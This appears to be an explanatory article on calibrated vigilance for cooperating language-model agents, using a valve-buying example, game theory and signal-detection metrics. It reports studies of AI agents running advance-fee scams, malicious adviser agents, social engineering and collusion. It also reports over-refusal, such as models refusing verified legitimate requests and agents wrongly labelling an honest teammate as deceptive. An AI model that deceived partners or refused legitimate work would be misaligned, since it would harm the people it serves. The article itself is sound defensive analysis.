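# Instilling calibrated vigilance in cooperative language-model agents

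## What vigilance means for an agent that cooperates

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from very large collections of text and then produces text of its own. Developers increasingly connect these models to tools that let them act. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that carry out multi-step tasks, browse the web and act for users who give them little further input. Such a system is a language-model agent.

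Many tasks given to agents involve other agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) mentions trading agents that negotiate on market platforms and personal assistants that arrange appointments with one another. Agents that work for different owners often have interests that overlap only partly. They have to cooperate to get anything done, but an agent that cooperates readily is open to exploitation, in which a partner gains at its expense by defecting, deceiving or manipulating it within the rules of the interaction. (Breaking into the agent's computer falls outside those rules and is handled by ordinary computer security.) Vigilance is the habit of weighing a partner's reliability and the content of its claims before relying on them. Vigilance is calibrated when the agent adjusts its caution to the evidence, the stakes and the resources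 needed for checking.

### A buyer agent and an unfamiliar supplier

Suppose a small company that makes water pumps uses an agent to buy parts. The company needs 500 valves, so the agent writes to several suppliers, whose own agents reply. The lowest offer comes from a supplier the company has never dealt with. That supplier's agent writes that the valves are in stock, meet the required pressure rating, and will ship within two days of payment in full. The buyer agent cannot inspect the warehouse. It can pay, buy the valves elsewhere at a higher price, or try to find out more before deciding.

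The supplier may be an honest partner, one that keeps its commitments and believes what it says. An honest partner can still be wrong, for instance because its stock list is a week out of date. The supplier may instead intend to take the money and ship nothing, or to ship cheaper valves that fail at the rated pressure. All of these suppliers could send identical first messages.

Researchers have begun to build situations like this one with actual models. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a marketplace of 100 agents instructed to describe their goods truthfully and list only what they own. In one version, 20 of them are also instructed to get money out of the others, for example by listing items they do not own and overstating the condition of what they sell.

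Fraudsters run a simpler scheme on real buy-and-sell sites, where they offer an item for free, ask for a delivery fee in advance and never deliver. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten language models play the seller in this scheme, with the same model playing the buyer, in 1,200 conversations. The buyer paid in 737 of them. Some seller models refused to take part or warned the buyer. In the 1,004 conversations where the seller did play its part, the buyer paid 73% of the time, usually by the third turn.

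Squire gave the buyer one of four sets of instructions. The "credulous" buyer needed only an account to send the money to, and it paid in 89% of the conversations in which the seller took part. The "cautious" buyer disliked paying in advance but would settle for one reassurance, such as paying half now and half on delivery. This did not protect it, because a fraudster can offer a split payment as easily as an honest seller can, and it paid in 92%. The "guarded" buyer wanted signs of a person it could find again, such as a full name or a phone number, and it paid in only 21%. But it could not call a phone number to check it, and it paid in all 16 conversations in which the model Kimi K3 invented one.

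Every seller in Squire's experiment was running the scam, so refusing to pay was always the right answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many honest sellers the guarded buyer would have turned away.

### Why cooperation invites defection

In game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, the supplier's temptation is part of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The table below uses the payoffs from *The Evolution of Cooperation*, by the political scientist Axelrod. Each cell lists the buyer's payoff first, then the supplier's.

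| | Supplier ships the valves | Supplier ships nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer withholds payment** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the buyer pays, the supplier gets 3 by shipping and 5 by keeping both the money and the valves. If the buyer withholds payment, the supplier gets 0 by shipping and 1 by keeping the valves. The supplier does better by defecting in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for the buyer. Two self-interested players who meet once will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. A buyer that pays in advance is in a weaker position still, because the supplier already has the money when it decides whether the buyer gets 3 or 0.

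The situation changes when the same two players meet repeatedly. Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs to a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and the simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It also won a second, larger tournament, whose entrants all knew the result of the first. Tit for Tat is a form of reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who defect.

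A player that reciprocates loses only one round to an exploiter and still gets the full gains from a partner that also reciprocates. Over ten rounds, a player that always cooperates scores 0 against a partner that always defects, while the partner scores 50. Tit for Tat loses the first round to the same partner and then defects too, ending with 9 points to the partner's 14. Two Tit for Tat players score 30 each.

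The pump company can rely on this only to a degree. Axelrod's argument requires that the players have a good chance of meeting again and that neither knows which meeting will be the last. A supplier that can reappear next week under another name has little to fear from a buyer's retaliation. Axelrod also found that a quick response to defection works better than a slow one, but a company may not learn that its valves are poor until the pumps start to leak. Players in the repeated game don't need messages because they can judge each other by their moves. On the first order, a new supplier has made no moves yet, so the buyer agent has only the supplier's claims to go on.

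### Epistemic vigilance

People are in a similar position whenever they learn something from someone else. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) starts from the observation that humans depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. If the lies and mistakes did more harm than the true information did good, people would be better off not listening. Since people communicate everywhere, Sperber and colleagues infer that they calibrate their trust well enough to benefit on average. They call the mental mechanisms that do this epistemic vigilance, where "epistemic" means "to do with knowledge". These mechanisms have two targets.

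One target of vigilance is the source. A reliable informant must be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both qualities depend on the topic and the circumstances. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom people can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Similarly, the supplier agent probably knows better than anyone how many valves are in its warehouse, but it has a motive to exaggerate their quality. Judging sources this finely takes effort, and people often fall back on a general impression of whether someone is trustworthy. They are also poor at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training.

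The other target is the content of the claim, which can be more or less believable whoever makes it. The listener checks whether the claim fits with what she already believes. Suppose that the buyer agent has a catalogue showing that the manufacturer stopped making this valve three years ago, and the supplier claims to have 500 new ones. If the buyer has little confidence in the supplier, it can reject the claim. If the supplier is authoritative and the catalogue is doubtful, it can correct its belief about the valve. If it has confidence in both, it needs to think harder about which is wrong.

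A cooperative agent should not change its answer merely because a user insists. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of language models under pressure from users, includes instructions for a model to recheck its answer when a user repeats a point, claims expertise or appeals to emotion, but not to change the answer for those reasons alone.

An agent can be vigilant and still trust others. Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust and compare it to walking down a crowded street. Walkers trust one another not to collide, but they also watch where everyone is going. They usually barely notice that they are doing this, and they watch more closely when somebody behaves oddly. Someone who distrusted the other walkers would stay at home. Similarly, a vigilant buyer agent may pay most of the suppliers it deals with.

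Some psychologists hold that people start from trust and examine a claim only when something prompts them to. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, each followed by a signal marking it as true or false. As they predicted, participants who were distracted during the "false" signal were more likely to remember the statement as true later. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care whether those statements were false. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as one about whether a man is a good father, and did not find automatic acceptance.

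Sperber and colleagues' second reply is that someone who becomes critical only when the circumstances call for it must be able to recognise those circumstances, which already takes vigilance. Likewise, an instruction to be careful with suspicious suppliers will help the buyer agent only if the agent checks every message for suspicious signs.

Sperber and colleagues were writing about minds that evolved to deal with liars, and a language model may have nothing comparable. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on three tasks, including choosing the best of four online listings for the same item while avoiding a scam. A second model, acting as an adviser, sent the agent suggestions at each step. When the adviser was malicious, the agents' success rate fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points. The models that did best without an adviser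 did not always hold up best against a malicious one. Capable agents also sometimes accept deals that leave them worse off than walking away.

The agents in these tests could often recognise malicious suggestions. Robinson and colleagues asked them to estimate the value of each suggested action from −1 to 1, and every model's average rating was below zero for malicious suggestions and above zero for helpful ones. An agent can therefore have the judgement that vigilance requires and still fail to act on it.

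### Two errors, and why general suspicion trades one for the other

Research on automation draws a similar distinction. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people come to rely on automatic systems, describes two opposite failures. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that works. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and they use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes good systems from bad ones. Unlike an autopilot, however, an exploitative supplier tries to seem more reliable than it is.

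The buyer agent can make the same two mistakes. Wrongful trust is relying on a partner or claim that the agent should have refused, and wrongful refusal is refusing an honest partner or a true claim. Wrongful trust loses the company money, while wrongful refusal means the company misses a good price and the honest supplier loses a sale. Wrongful refusal can also do lasting damage, because a supplier that plays Tit for Tat will refuse the agent in return.

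An invented example shows how the two errors are connected. In one year, 100 new suppliers write to the buyer agent, 80 of them honest and 20 exploitative. The agent pays 76 of the honest suppliers and 10 of the exploitative ones, which makes 4 wrongful refusals and 10 cases of wrongful trust. The company then instructs the agent to be more suspicious of everybody. The agent now requires a more convincing message before it pays, but it has no new information about any supplier. Some honest suppliers write clumsy messages, and some exploitative ones write excellent ones. The agent pays only 3 exploitative suppliers but also only 58 honest ones, so wrongful trust falls from 10 cases to 3 while wrongful refusals rise from 4 to 22.

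Whether the company is better off depends on how much it gains from an honest sale and loses from a dishonest one. Either way, the agent has not become better at telling honest suppliers from dishonest ones. To do that, it needs evidence that tends to differ between them, such as a test certificate it can confirm with the laboratory.

Experiments show that agents can be harmed by trusting advice too much or too little. In tests by Robinson and colleagues, honest advice raised the success rate by an average of 19.9 percentage points, to 91.1%. An agent that ignored every adviser would avoid the damage from malicious advice but lose this gain. Squire reports a smaller case in which a habit meant to protect one of the buyers led it to dismiss a genuine warning about the scam as a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to take control of a model.

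### The defences

Developers can make an agent harder to exploit in several ways. The simplest is to instruct it to be suspicious. They can also have it build a model of its partner by estimating what type of supplier it is dealing with and what that supplier wants. The agent can check claims before acting on them, for example by confirming the valves' certificate with the laboratory that issued it. It can keep a partner record of how a particular supplier behaved earlier, and consult the supplier's reputation, meaning information from others about the supplier's past conduct. Developers can also give the agent more time to reason before it answers, or train it through repeated dealings that reward reciprocity.

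## How much caution a situation calls for

We can calculate how cautious the buyer agent should be. Suppose the 500 valves cost $5,000 from the company's usual supplier and $4,000 from the new one. If the new supplier is honest, the company saves $1,000. If it takes the money and ships nothing, the company loses $4,000 and still has to buy the valves from its usual supplier. Before paying, the agent can spend $100 to have a laboratory confirm the valves' test certificate. In hundreds of dollars, the gain from an honest deal is b = 10, the loss from exploitation is l = 40 and the cost of a check is k = 1. The calculation also needs p, the chance that this supplier will exploit the company.

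### The trust threshold

Without a check, the agent can only pay or refuse. Refusing earns nothing, since the company then buys at the usual price. Paying earns b if the supplier is honest, which has probability 1 − p, and loses l otherwise. On average, paying therefore earns

(1 − p)b − pl

This is positive when p is below the trust threshold, b/(b + l). For the valves, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%.

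The agent should refuse a deal if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the supplier is exploitative, because one bad deal wipes out the gains from four good ones. At 30%, it should refuse even though the supplier is probably honest.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 suppliers were exploitative. The agent first paid 76 honest suppliers and 10 exploitative ones, which earns 760 − 400 = 360 with these numbers. After the company told it to be more suspicious, it paid 58 honest suppliers and 3 exploitative ones, which earns 580 − 120 = 460, so the extra suspicion was worth $10,000. But if the company could recover most of a lost payment, so that l was only 10, the trusting agent would earn 660 and the suspicious one 550.

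Payment terms also change the threshold. If the supplier accepts half the money now and half on delivery, the most the company can lose falls to 20 and the threshold rises to 33%, while p stays the same.

### The checking band

Now suppose the agent can run a check that is never wrong. It pays k every time, buys from the honest suppliers and turns away the exploitative ones, so it earns (1 − p)b − k on average. This is better than refusing everybody if (1 − p)b is greater than k, that is, if p is below 1 − k/b. It is better than paying without a check if the expected loss it prevents, pl, is greater than k, that is, if p is above k/l. For the valves, the agent should check when p is between 2.5% and 90%. Below 2.5%, it would spend $100 to avoid an expected loss of less than $100. Above 90%, honest suppliers are so rare that the savings don't cover the cost of finding them.

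Physicians face a similar choice when a patient may have a disease. Treating the patient corresponds to paying a supplier. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two such limits on the probability of disease. Below the lower limit the physician withholds treatment, above the upper limit she treats without testing, and in between she tests first.

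Order size affects whether a check is worth buying, even though it doesn't change the trust threshold. If the order is ten times as large, the gain and the loss both grow tenfold, so the threshold stays at 20%. But the check still costs $100, so it is now worth buying whenever p is between 0.25% and 99%. If the order is a tenth of the original size, a $100 check is never worth buying. A perfect check is worth the most when p is at the trust threshold, where paying and refusing are equally good. Its value there is bl/(b + l), which is $800 for the original order and $80 for the small one.

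### Checks that make mistakes

Real checks are less reliable. Suppose that this one wrongly refuses 10% of honest suppliers, perhaps because their certificates have expired, and passes 20% of exploitative ones, who have copied somebody else's certificate. The agent now buys from 90% of the honest suppliers and 20% of the exploitative ones, so it earns

0.9 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × 40 × p − 1 = 8 − 17p

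Paying without a check earns 10 − 50p. Checking earns more than that when 33p is greater than 2, or p is above about 6%, and more than refusing everybody when p is below 8/17, or about 47%. The range of p where checking is best is less than half as wide as it was for the perfect check.

| Chance of exploitation | Pay without checking | Perfect check | Imperfect check | Best choice with the imperfect check |
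|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.0 | 8.8 | 7.7 | Pay |
| 5% | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7.2 | Pay |
| 20% | 0 | 7.0 | 4.6 | Check |
| 40% | −10.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 | Check |
| 60% | −20.0 | 3.0 | −2.2 | Refuse |

A check is useful only if its result can change what the agent does. Suppose that 60 out of 100 suppliers are exploitative. The check passes 36 of the 40 honest suppliers and 12 of the exploitative ones, so 25% of the suppliers that pass are exploitative. That is above the 20% threshold, so the agent should refuse even the suppliers that pass, and it may as well not check. If only 10 out of 1,000 suppliers are exploitative, the check fails 8 of those and 99 honest ones. A supplier that fails has only a 7% chance of being exploitative, so the agent should pay it anyway.

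A check may cost more than it saves, even if it can change the decision. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), Chu and Huang found that six of seven language models bought a check that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by 0.046.

How cautious the agent should be therefore depends on how common exploitation is among similar suppliers (the base rate), what the company stands to gain and lose, and how good the check is. A fixed instruction to "be careful with new suppliers" doesn't account for any of these. With the imperfect check, that instruction would be too strict where 2% of suppliers are exploitative and too lax where 60% are.

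### Partners that come back

These calculations leave out future orders. Suppose the agent runs the imperfect check on all 100 suppliers from the earlier example. It buys from 72 honest suppliers and 4 exploitative ones, and after paying for the checks it earns 720 − 160 − 100 = 460, the same as the suspicious agent. But the suspicious agent turned away 22 honest suppliers, while the checking agent turns away only 8, and any of these honest suppliers might have sold the company valves for years.

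Future orders can change the trust threshold a great deal. Suppose an honest supplier will fill three more orders worth 10 each if the agent accepts the first one, and will never write again if the agent refuses. Suppose also that an exploitative supplier cheats on the first order, after which the agent stops dealing with it. Paying now then gains 40 from an honest supplier and loses 40 to an exploitative one, so the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. The second assumption is weaker than the first, because a patient exploiter could deliver three small orders on time to win a large one.

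Something similar may explain why people are often generous to strangers they will never meet again. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (2011) describes simulations in which this generosity arises as a by-product of selection for good decisions about reciprocity under uncertainty.

### How one mistake starts a feud

Retaliation for a wrongful refusal can continue long after the mistake. Suppose the buyer and a supplier have traded without dispute for months, both playing Tit for Tat with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before the second order in the table below, the buyer agent misreads a genuine certificate as a forgery and withholds payment.

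| Order | Buyer | Supplier | Buyer's payoff | Supplier's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

On the third order, the supplier copies the buyer's defection while the buyer copies the supplier's earlier cooperation. They swap roles on the fourth order and keep alternating, so each now averages 2.5 per order instead of 3. If the supplier also defects by mistake on an order where it should have cooperated, both players will defect from then on and get 1 each per order.

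Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even extremely rare mistakes make Tit for Tat perform much worse. Rarer mistakes start fewer feuds, but each feud lasts longer because only another mistake can end it. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, give a formula for the long-run payoff of two players who almost always follow Tit for Tat. If mistaken defections and mistaken cooperation are equally likely, each player averages 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. If all mistakes are defections, the average falls to 1. The second case is the worry with an overcautious agent, because all its mistakes are refusals to cooperate.

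Mistakes also harm strategies written by language models. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using three styles of prompt. He then simulated small populations in which the more successful strategies spread until only one attitude was left. Without mistakes, aggression took over in an average of 13% of runs across the twelve combinations of model and prompt. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping, the average rose to 29%, with an increase for every combination. The strategies ran as fixed computer code, so the result may not carry over to agents that decide afresh on each move. But such agents also seem to have trouble recovering, as *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports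 that earlier experiments found both people and language models struggle to restore trust after a betrayal.

### Forgiving one defection in three

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. Generous Tit for Tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability q. If both players use it with q = 1/3, a mistaken defection leads to an average of two retaliatory defections before cooperation resumes.

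The right value of q is the highest that doesn't make defection profitable for the partner. If the buyer plays Generous Tit for Tat and both sides expect to keep trading indefinitely, the supplier has two simple ways to exploit the buyer.

1. It can defect once and then go back to cooperating. The defection earns it 5 where it would have earned 3, a gain of 2. On the next order, the buyer retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the supplier then gets 0 where it would have got 3. Its expected loss is 3(1 − q). Defecting once pays if 2 is greater than 3(1 − q), which means that q is above 1/3.
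2. It can defect every time. The buyer cooperates with probability q, so the supplier averages 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q. This is more than the 3 it would get from cooperation if q is above 1/2.

The buyer has to deter both, so it should forgive no more than one defection in three. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) gives the general rule. The probability q of forgiving a defection must stay below the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. This limit holds against any partner, including one that remembers the whole history of the game.

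A buyer that forgives more than this invites exploitation. If q is one half, a supplier that defects on every second order averages 3.25, while the buyer's average falls from 3 to 2. Any supplier that cares about its own payoff and works out the buyer's rule has a reason to start cheating, even if it isn't dishonest by nature.

This calculation uses the supplier's payoffs, which the buyer may not know. If the supplier could earn 5.5 by cheating, the limit would fall to one in six. The limit also falls if the relationship may end. If the chance of another order is d, the supplier's expected loss from retaliation is multiplied by d, so q must stay below 1 − 2/(3d). The limit is 26% when d is 90% and 17% when d is 80%. When d is two thirds or lower, even a buyer that never forgives cannot deter a single defection.

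Forgiveness also lowers a player's score against a partner that always defects. Over ten rounds, a player that forgives one defection in three averages 6 points, compared with 9 for strict Tit for Tat, and the defector's average score rises from 14 to 26.

Nowak and Sigmund found almost the same rule by simulation in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992). As Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe it, the simulation began with 99 randomly chosen strategies and one that nearly always played Tit for Tat, and strategies with higher payoffs became more common. At first, the strategies closest to constant defection spread by exploiting the others. Near-Tit for Tat then took over, and much later it gave way to the strategy closest to forgiving one defection in three. *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies*, a set of lecture notes on this model, adds that the order of events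 matters, because constant defectors decline only when they run out of players to exploit, and they return if the surviving strategy is too forgiving.

How much an agent should forgive therefore depends on the base rate, just as the trust threshold does. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Zagorsky and colleagues studied a version of the game in which players take turns, as buyers and suppliers often do. They concluded that mistakes make forgiveness essential, but that it fails when exploiters dominate the population or cooperation is worth too little.

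People seem to respond well to generosity. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had people play against computer programs. Some programs were extortionate and took the larger share of any gains, while others were generous and accepted the smaller share. People cooperated 67.7% of the time with the generous programs and 34.2% of the time with the extortionate ones, and the generous programs earned over 18% more.

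In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compare generosity with two other remedies. One is contrition, in which a player that defected by mistake accepts the retaliation and keeps cooperating. They found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to mistakes, and that contrition works even better against those who have. A contrite buyer agent has to notice its own mistakes. When the supplier stops shipping, for example, the buyer could recheck the certificate it rejected.

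The other remedy is to switch moves whenever the last payoff was low. According to Hilbe and colleagues, two players who do this restore cooperation after at most one round. But with Axelrod's payoffs, a player using this rule cooperates on every second order with a supplier that never ships anything. The supplier averages 3 per order, the same as it would earn by being honest.

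## Measuring exploitation and the cost to honest partners together

A developer who wants to know whether a defence works has to count both wrongful trust and wrongful refusal. A test in which every partner is an attacker, like Squire's, counts only wrongful trust, so a buyer agent that refused everyone would get a perfect score without buying anything.

Some current models resist most attacks but often refuse legitimate requests. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) tested agents against social engineering, in which an attacker deceives the target into doing something harmful. Attacks succeeded in 7.1% of evaluations of Claude Opus 5 and 14.3% of evaluations of MiniMax-M3. The study also included 84 legitimate requests, half in Chinese and half in English. Even after verification had confirmed a request was legitimate, Claude Opus 5 refused 32.1% of the time and MiniMax-M3 refused 51.2% of the time.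 A company choosing a model from the attack results alone would not know about these refusals.

Suspicion can also do harm when there is no attacker. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) describes teams of language-model agents that choose chess moves by discussion and voting. In one game without an imposter, three agents unanimously labelled the output of a weaker but honest teammate as deception. A test in which every team contained an imposter could not have revealed this.

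### A minimum design

To test a defence for the buyer agent, a developer needs at least four sets of trials, in which the agent faces honest suppliers and exploitative suppliers, each with and without the defence. The developer should keep the model, orders and prices the same throughout and record what both sides earn.

The honest and exploitative suppliers must also match in everything that shouldn't affect the decision. If only the exploitative ones write in broken English, the agent can pass the test by rejecting bad grammar. But they should differ in something a careful buyer could discover, such as whether the laboratory has a record of the certificate, because no agent can tell them apart if they provide identical evidence. *Trust No Tool* (2026) tests agents that rely on untrusted tools in this way. Each malicious case is paired with a safe one that has the same purpose and a similar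 appearance, but also has a safeguard, such as a review or an audit, that the malicious case lacks. Some of the honest suppliers should make mistakes, since the agent will meet suppliers like that too.

The trials without a defence show whether there is any exploitation to prevent. In *ORBIT*, a framework for testing defences in groups of agents, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) had some agents collude while allocating software tasks. The colluders gained no advantage over the others even without a defence. If the researchers had tested only defended agents, every defence would have seemed to work.

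In the exploitative trials, the developer should also check whether the agent got its valves. After refusing the fraudster, the agent still has to order from the usual supplier, and if it simply stops, it has failed the task. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) recommends scoring task completion during attacks because this separates a defence that blocks the attack from one that stops the agent from working.

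### Discrimination and bias

Such a test measures H, the share of honest partners that the agent trusts, and F, the share of exploitative partners that it trusts. The wrongful refusal rate is 1 − H, and the wrongful trust rate is F.

Trust here means paying the supplier. A buyer agent that asks for a certificate has neither paid nor refused. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, point out that standard safety tests often score a clarifying question as a refusal. A better test scores the agent's final decision and separately records the loss caused by the delay.

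Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, turns H and F into a measure of discrimination and a measure of bias:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

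The formulas come from a simple model of the decision. The agent forms an impression of how trustworthy each supplier is and pays the suppliers it rates above some cutoff. Its impressions of honest and exploitative suppliers each follow a bell curve, with a higher average for the honest ones. The distance between the two averages is d′. An agent with a d′ of 0 can't tell the two kinds of supplier apart. The bias c is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the averages. The agent trusts readily when c is negative and reluctantly when c is positive.

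### Two buyer agents compared

Suppose agent A pays 90% of honest suppliers and 60% of exploitative ones, while agent B pays 60% and 20%. For agent A, z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is 0.25, so d′ is about 1.03 and c is about −0.77. For agent B, z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.10 and c is about +0.29.

B pays a third as many exploitative suppliers as A does, mostly because its cutoff is stricter. It is hardly better at telling exploitative suppliers from honest ones. If A kept its d′ but used B's cutoff, it would pay 59% of honest suppliers and 21% of exploitative ones, almost the same as B.

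Which agent earns more depends on the base rate. With the valve order's gain of 10 and loss of 40, and a chance p of exploitation, an agent earns an average of

10H(1 − p) − 40Fp

This comes to 9 − 33p for A and 6 − 14p for B. They break even when p is 3/19, or about 16%. The table also includes an agent C with a d′ of about 2, which perhaps has some way of confirming certificates. (The earnings ignore the cost of doing so.)

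| Buyer | H | F | d′ | c | Earnings if 5% exploit | Earnings if 30% exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.03 | −0.77 | 7.35 | −0.9 |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | +0.29 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Agent C | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0 | 7.66 | 3.96 |
| Pays everyone | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 7.5 | −5.0 |
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

C earns more than A and B whether 5% or 30% of suppliers are exploitative. A's judgement does worse than a fixed rule in both cases. At 5%, A earns slightly less than a buyer that pays everyone, and at 30%, it does worse than one that never buys from new suppliers.

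The same model gives the cutoff that earns the most, which is

c = ln[40p / (10(1 − p))] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. At the 20% trust threshold, this is 0, so the best cutoff is exactly at the midpoint. For an agent with a d′ of about 1, the best c is about −1.5 when 5% of suppliers are exploitative and about +0.5 when 30% are. A fixed c therefore has the same drawback as a fixed instruction to be careful, however good the agent's d′.

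Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models on safe and dangerous requests while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The models differed greatly in d′, which measures how well they distinguished the two kinds of request. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering, but the prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′.

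### Where d′ misleads

The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is the log-linear correction. If the agent trusts n out of N honest partners, the corrected H is (n + 0.5)/(N + 1), and F is corrected the same way. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones. The correction makes the result depend on the number of partners tested. An agent that makes no mistakes gets a d′ of 3.4 if it meets 10 partners of each kind, but 5.2 if it meets 100.

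d′ is also unstable when rates are close to 0 or 1. If an agent trusts 98 out of 100 honest partners and 97 out of 100 exploitative ones, a few changed decisions would change d′ a lot. *Correction or Manipulation?*, which applies d′ to agents under pressure from users, treats its estimates for one model as uninterpretable because that model gave in nearly every time.

Even with moderate rates, small tests can't separate similar agents. If A and B each met 100 honest and 100 exploitative suppliers, the standard error of each d′ would be about 0.2, so their difference of 0.07 could easily be chance. With 15 of each kind, the standard error would be about 0.5. Gupta and Tanwisuth evaluated their three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

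The model also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may be false for suppliers because some fraudsters are clumsy and others are skilled. Suppose that impressions of exploitative suppliers are spread 1.5 times as widely as those of honest ones, and that the two averages differ by one standard deviation of the honest curve. An agent with a low cutoff that pays 90% of honest suppliers would have a measured d′ of about 1.09. If it raised its cutoff until it paid 60% of them, its measured d′ would fall to about 0.75, although its ability to judge suppliers had not changed. To guard against this error, a developer can measure H and F at several levels of caution and plot one against the other. Reporting H and F next to d′ and c also lets readers check the calculation.

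### Other ways to keep score

In repeated games, researchers can compare payoffs directly. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a partner that always defects, a player that also always defects scores 10 points, one more than Tit for Tat. A test against an exploiter alone therefore ranks constant defection above reciprocity. Adding a game against a copy of the same player corrects this, because Tit for Tat scores three times as much as constant defection in that game. But a copy is unusually easy to cooperate with because it shares all the agent's habits, unlike an honest stranger.

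*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adds an unconditional cooperator as a partner. The researchers trained agents to play a game in which two players divide items that they value differently. Against a constant defector, the trained agents averaged 82.0 and the defector 86.5, whereas an unconditional cooperator got 68.3 and the defector 141.7. The trained agents averaged 109.8 when they played copies of themselves. Both results suggest that the agents cooperate without being easy to exploit. But against the unconditional cooperator, the trained agents scored 134 and their partner scored 102.7. They took advantage of a harmless partner, which their own score alone would not have shown.

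*When Agents Lie* (2026) uses the gap between the payoffs of two groups of agents as its main measure of exploitation. The gap shows who gained at whose expense, but it can be small when everyone does badly, as when two agents always defect and get the same payoff.

In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), 12 buyer agents deal with 12 sellers of used cars, some of which advertise poor cars as good ones. The deceptive sellers took less than 5% of the revenue when there were 3 of them and 10–17% when there were 9, while the buyers cut their bidding from about 10 bids per time step to 6. Both figures are useful, but neither isolates the buyers' judgement. Bids may have fallen because the buyers wrongly refused honest sellers, or because only 3 honest sellers were left. Revenue share also depends on the base rate of deceptive sellers. With the same H and F, exploitative suppliers would receive 10% of agent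 B's payments if they were 25% of suppliers, and half if they were 75%.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) has a language model read whole negotiations and rate the credulity of a less informed agent from 0 (ignores the opponent's claims) to 4 (trusts fully, even against its own interest), with the midpoint for an agent that evaluates claims critically. These ratings can detect gullible behaviour in a deal that happened to turn out well, but they do not measure how much the agent lost by being gullible. An agent that dismisses an honest seller's claims can also get the same low rating as one that dismisses lies. The study rates the better informed agent's honesty too, so a researcher could compare the two scores.

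Tests of odd but harmless requests detect only wrongful refusal. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) treats reduced spending on verification as a sign of trust. Chu and Huang calculate how much worse each decision is than the best possible policy's, a measure that counts both unnecessary checks and useful checks the agent skipped. That calculation needs a scenario with known probabilities and losses.

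### Benchmarks that score collaboration and security

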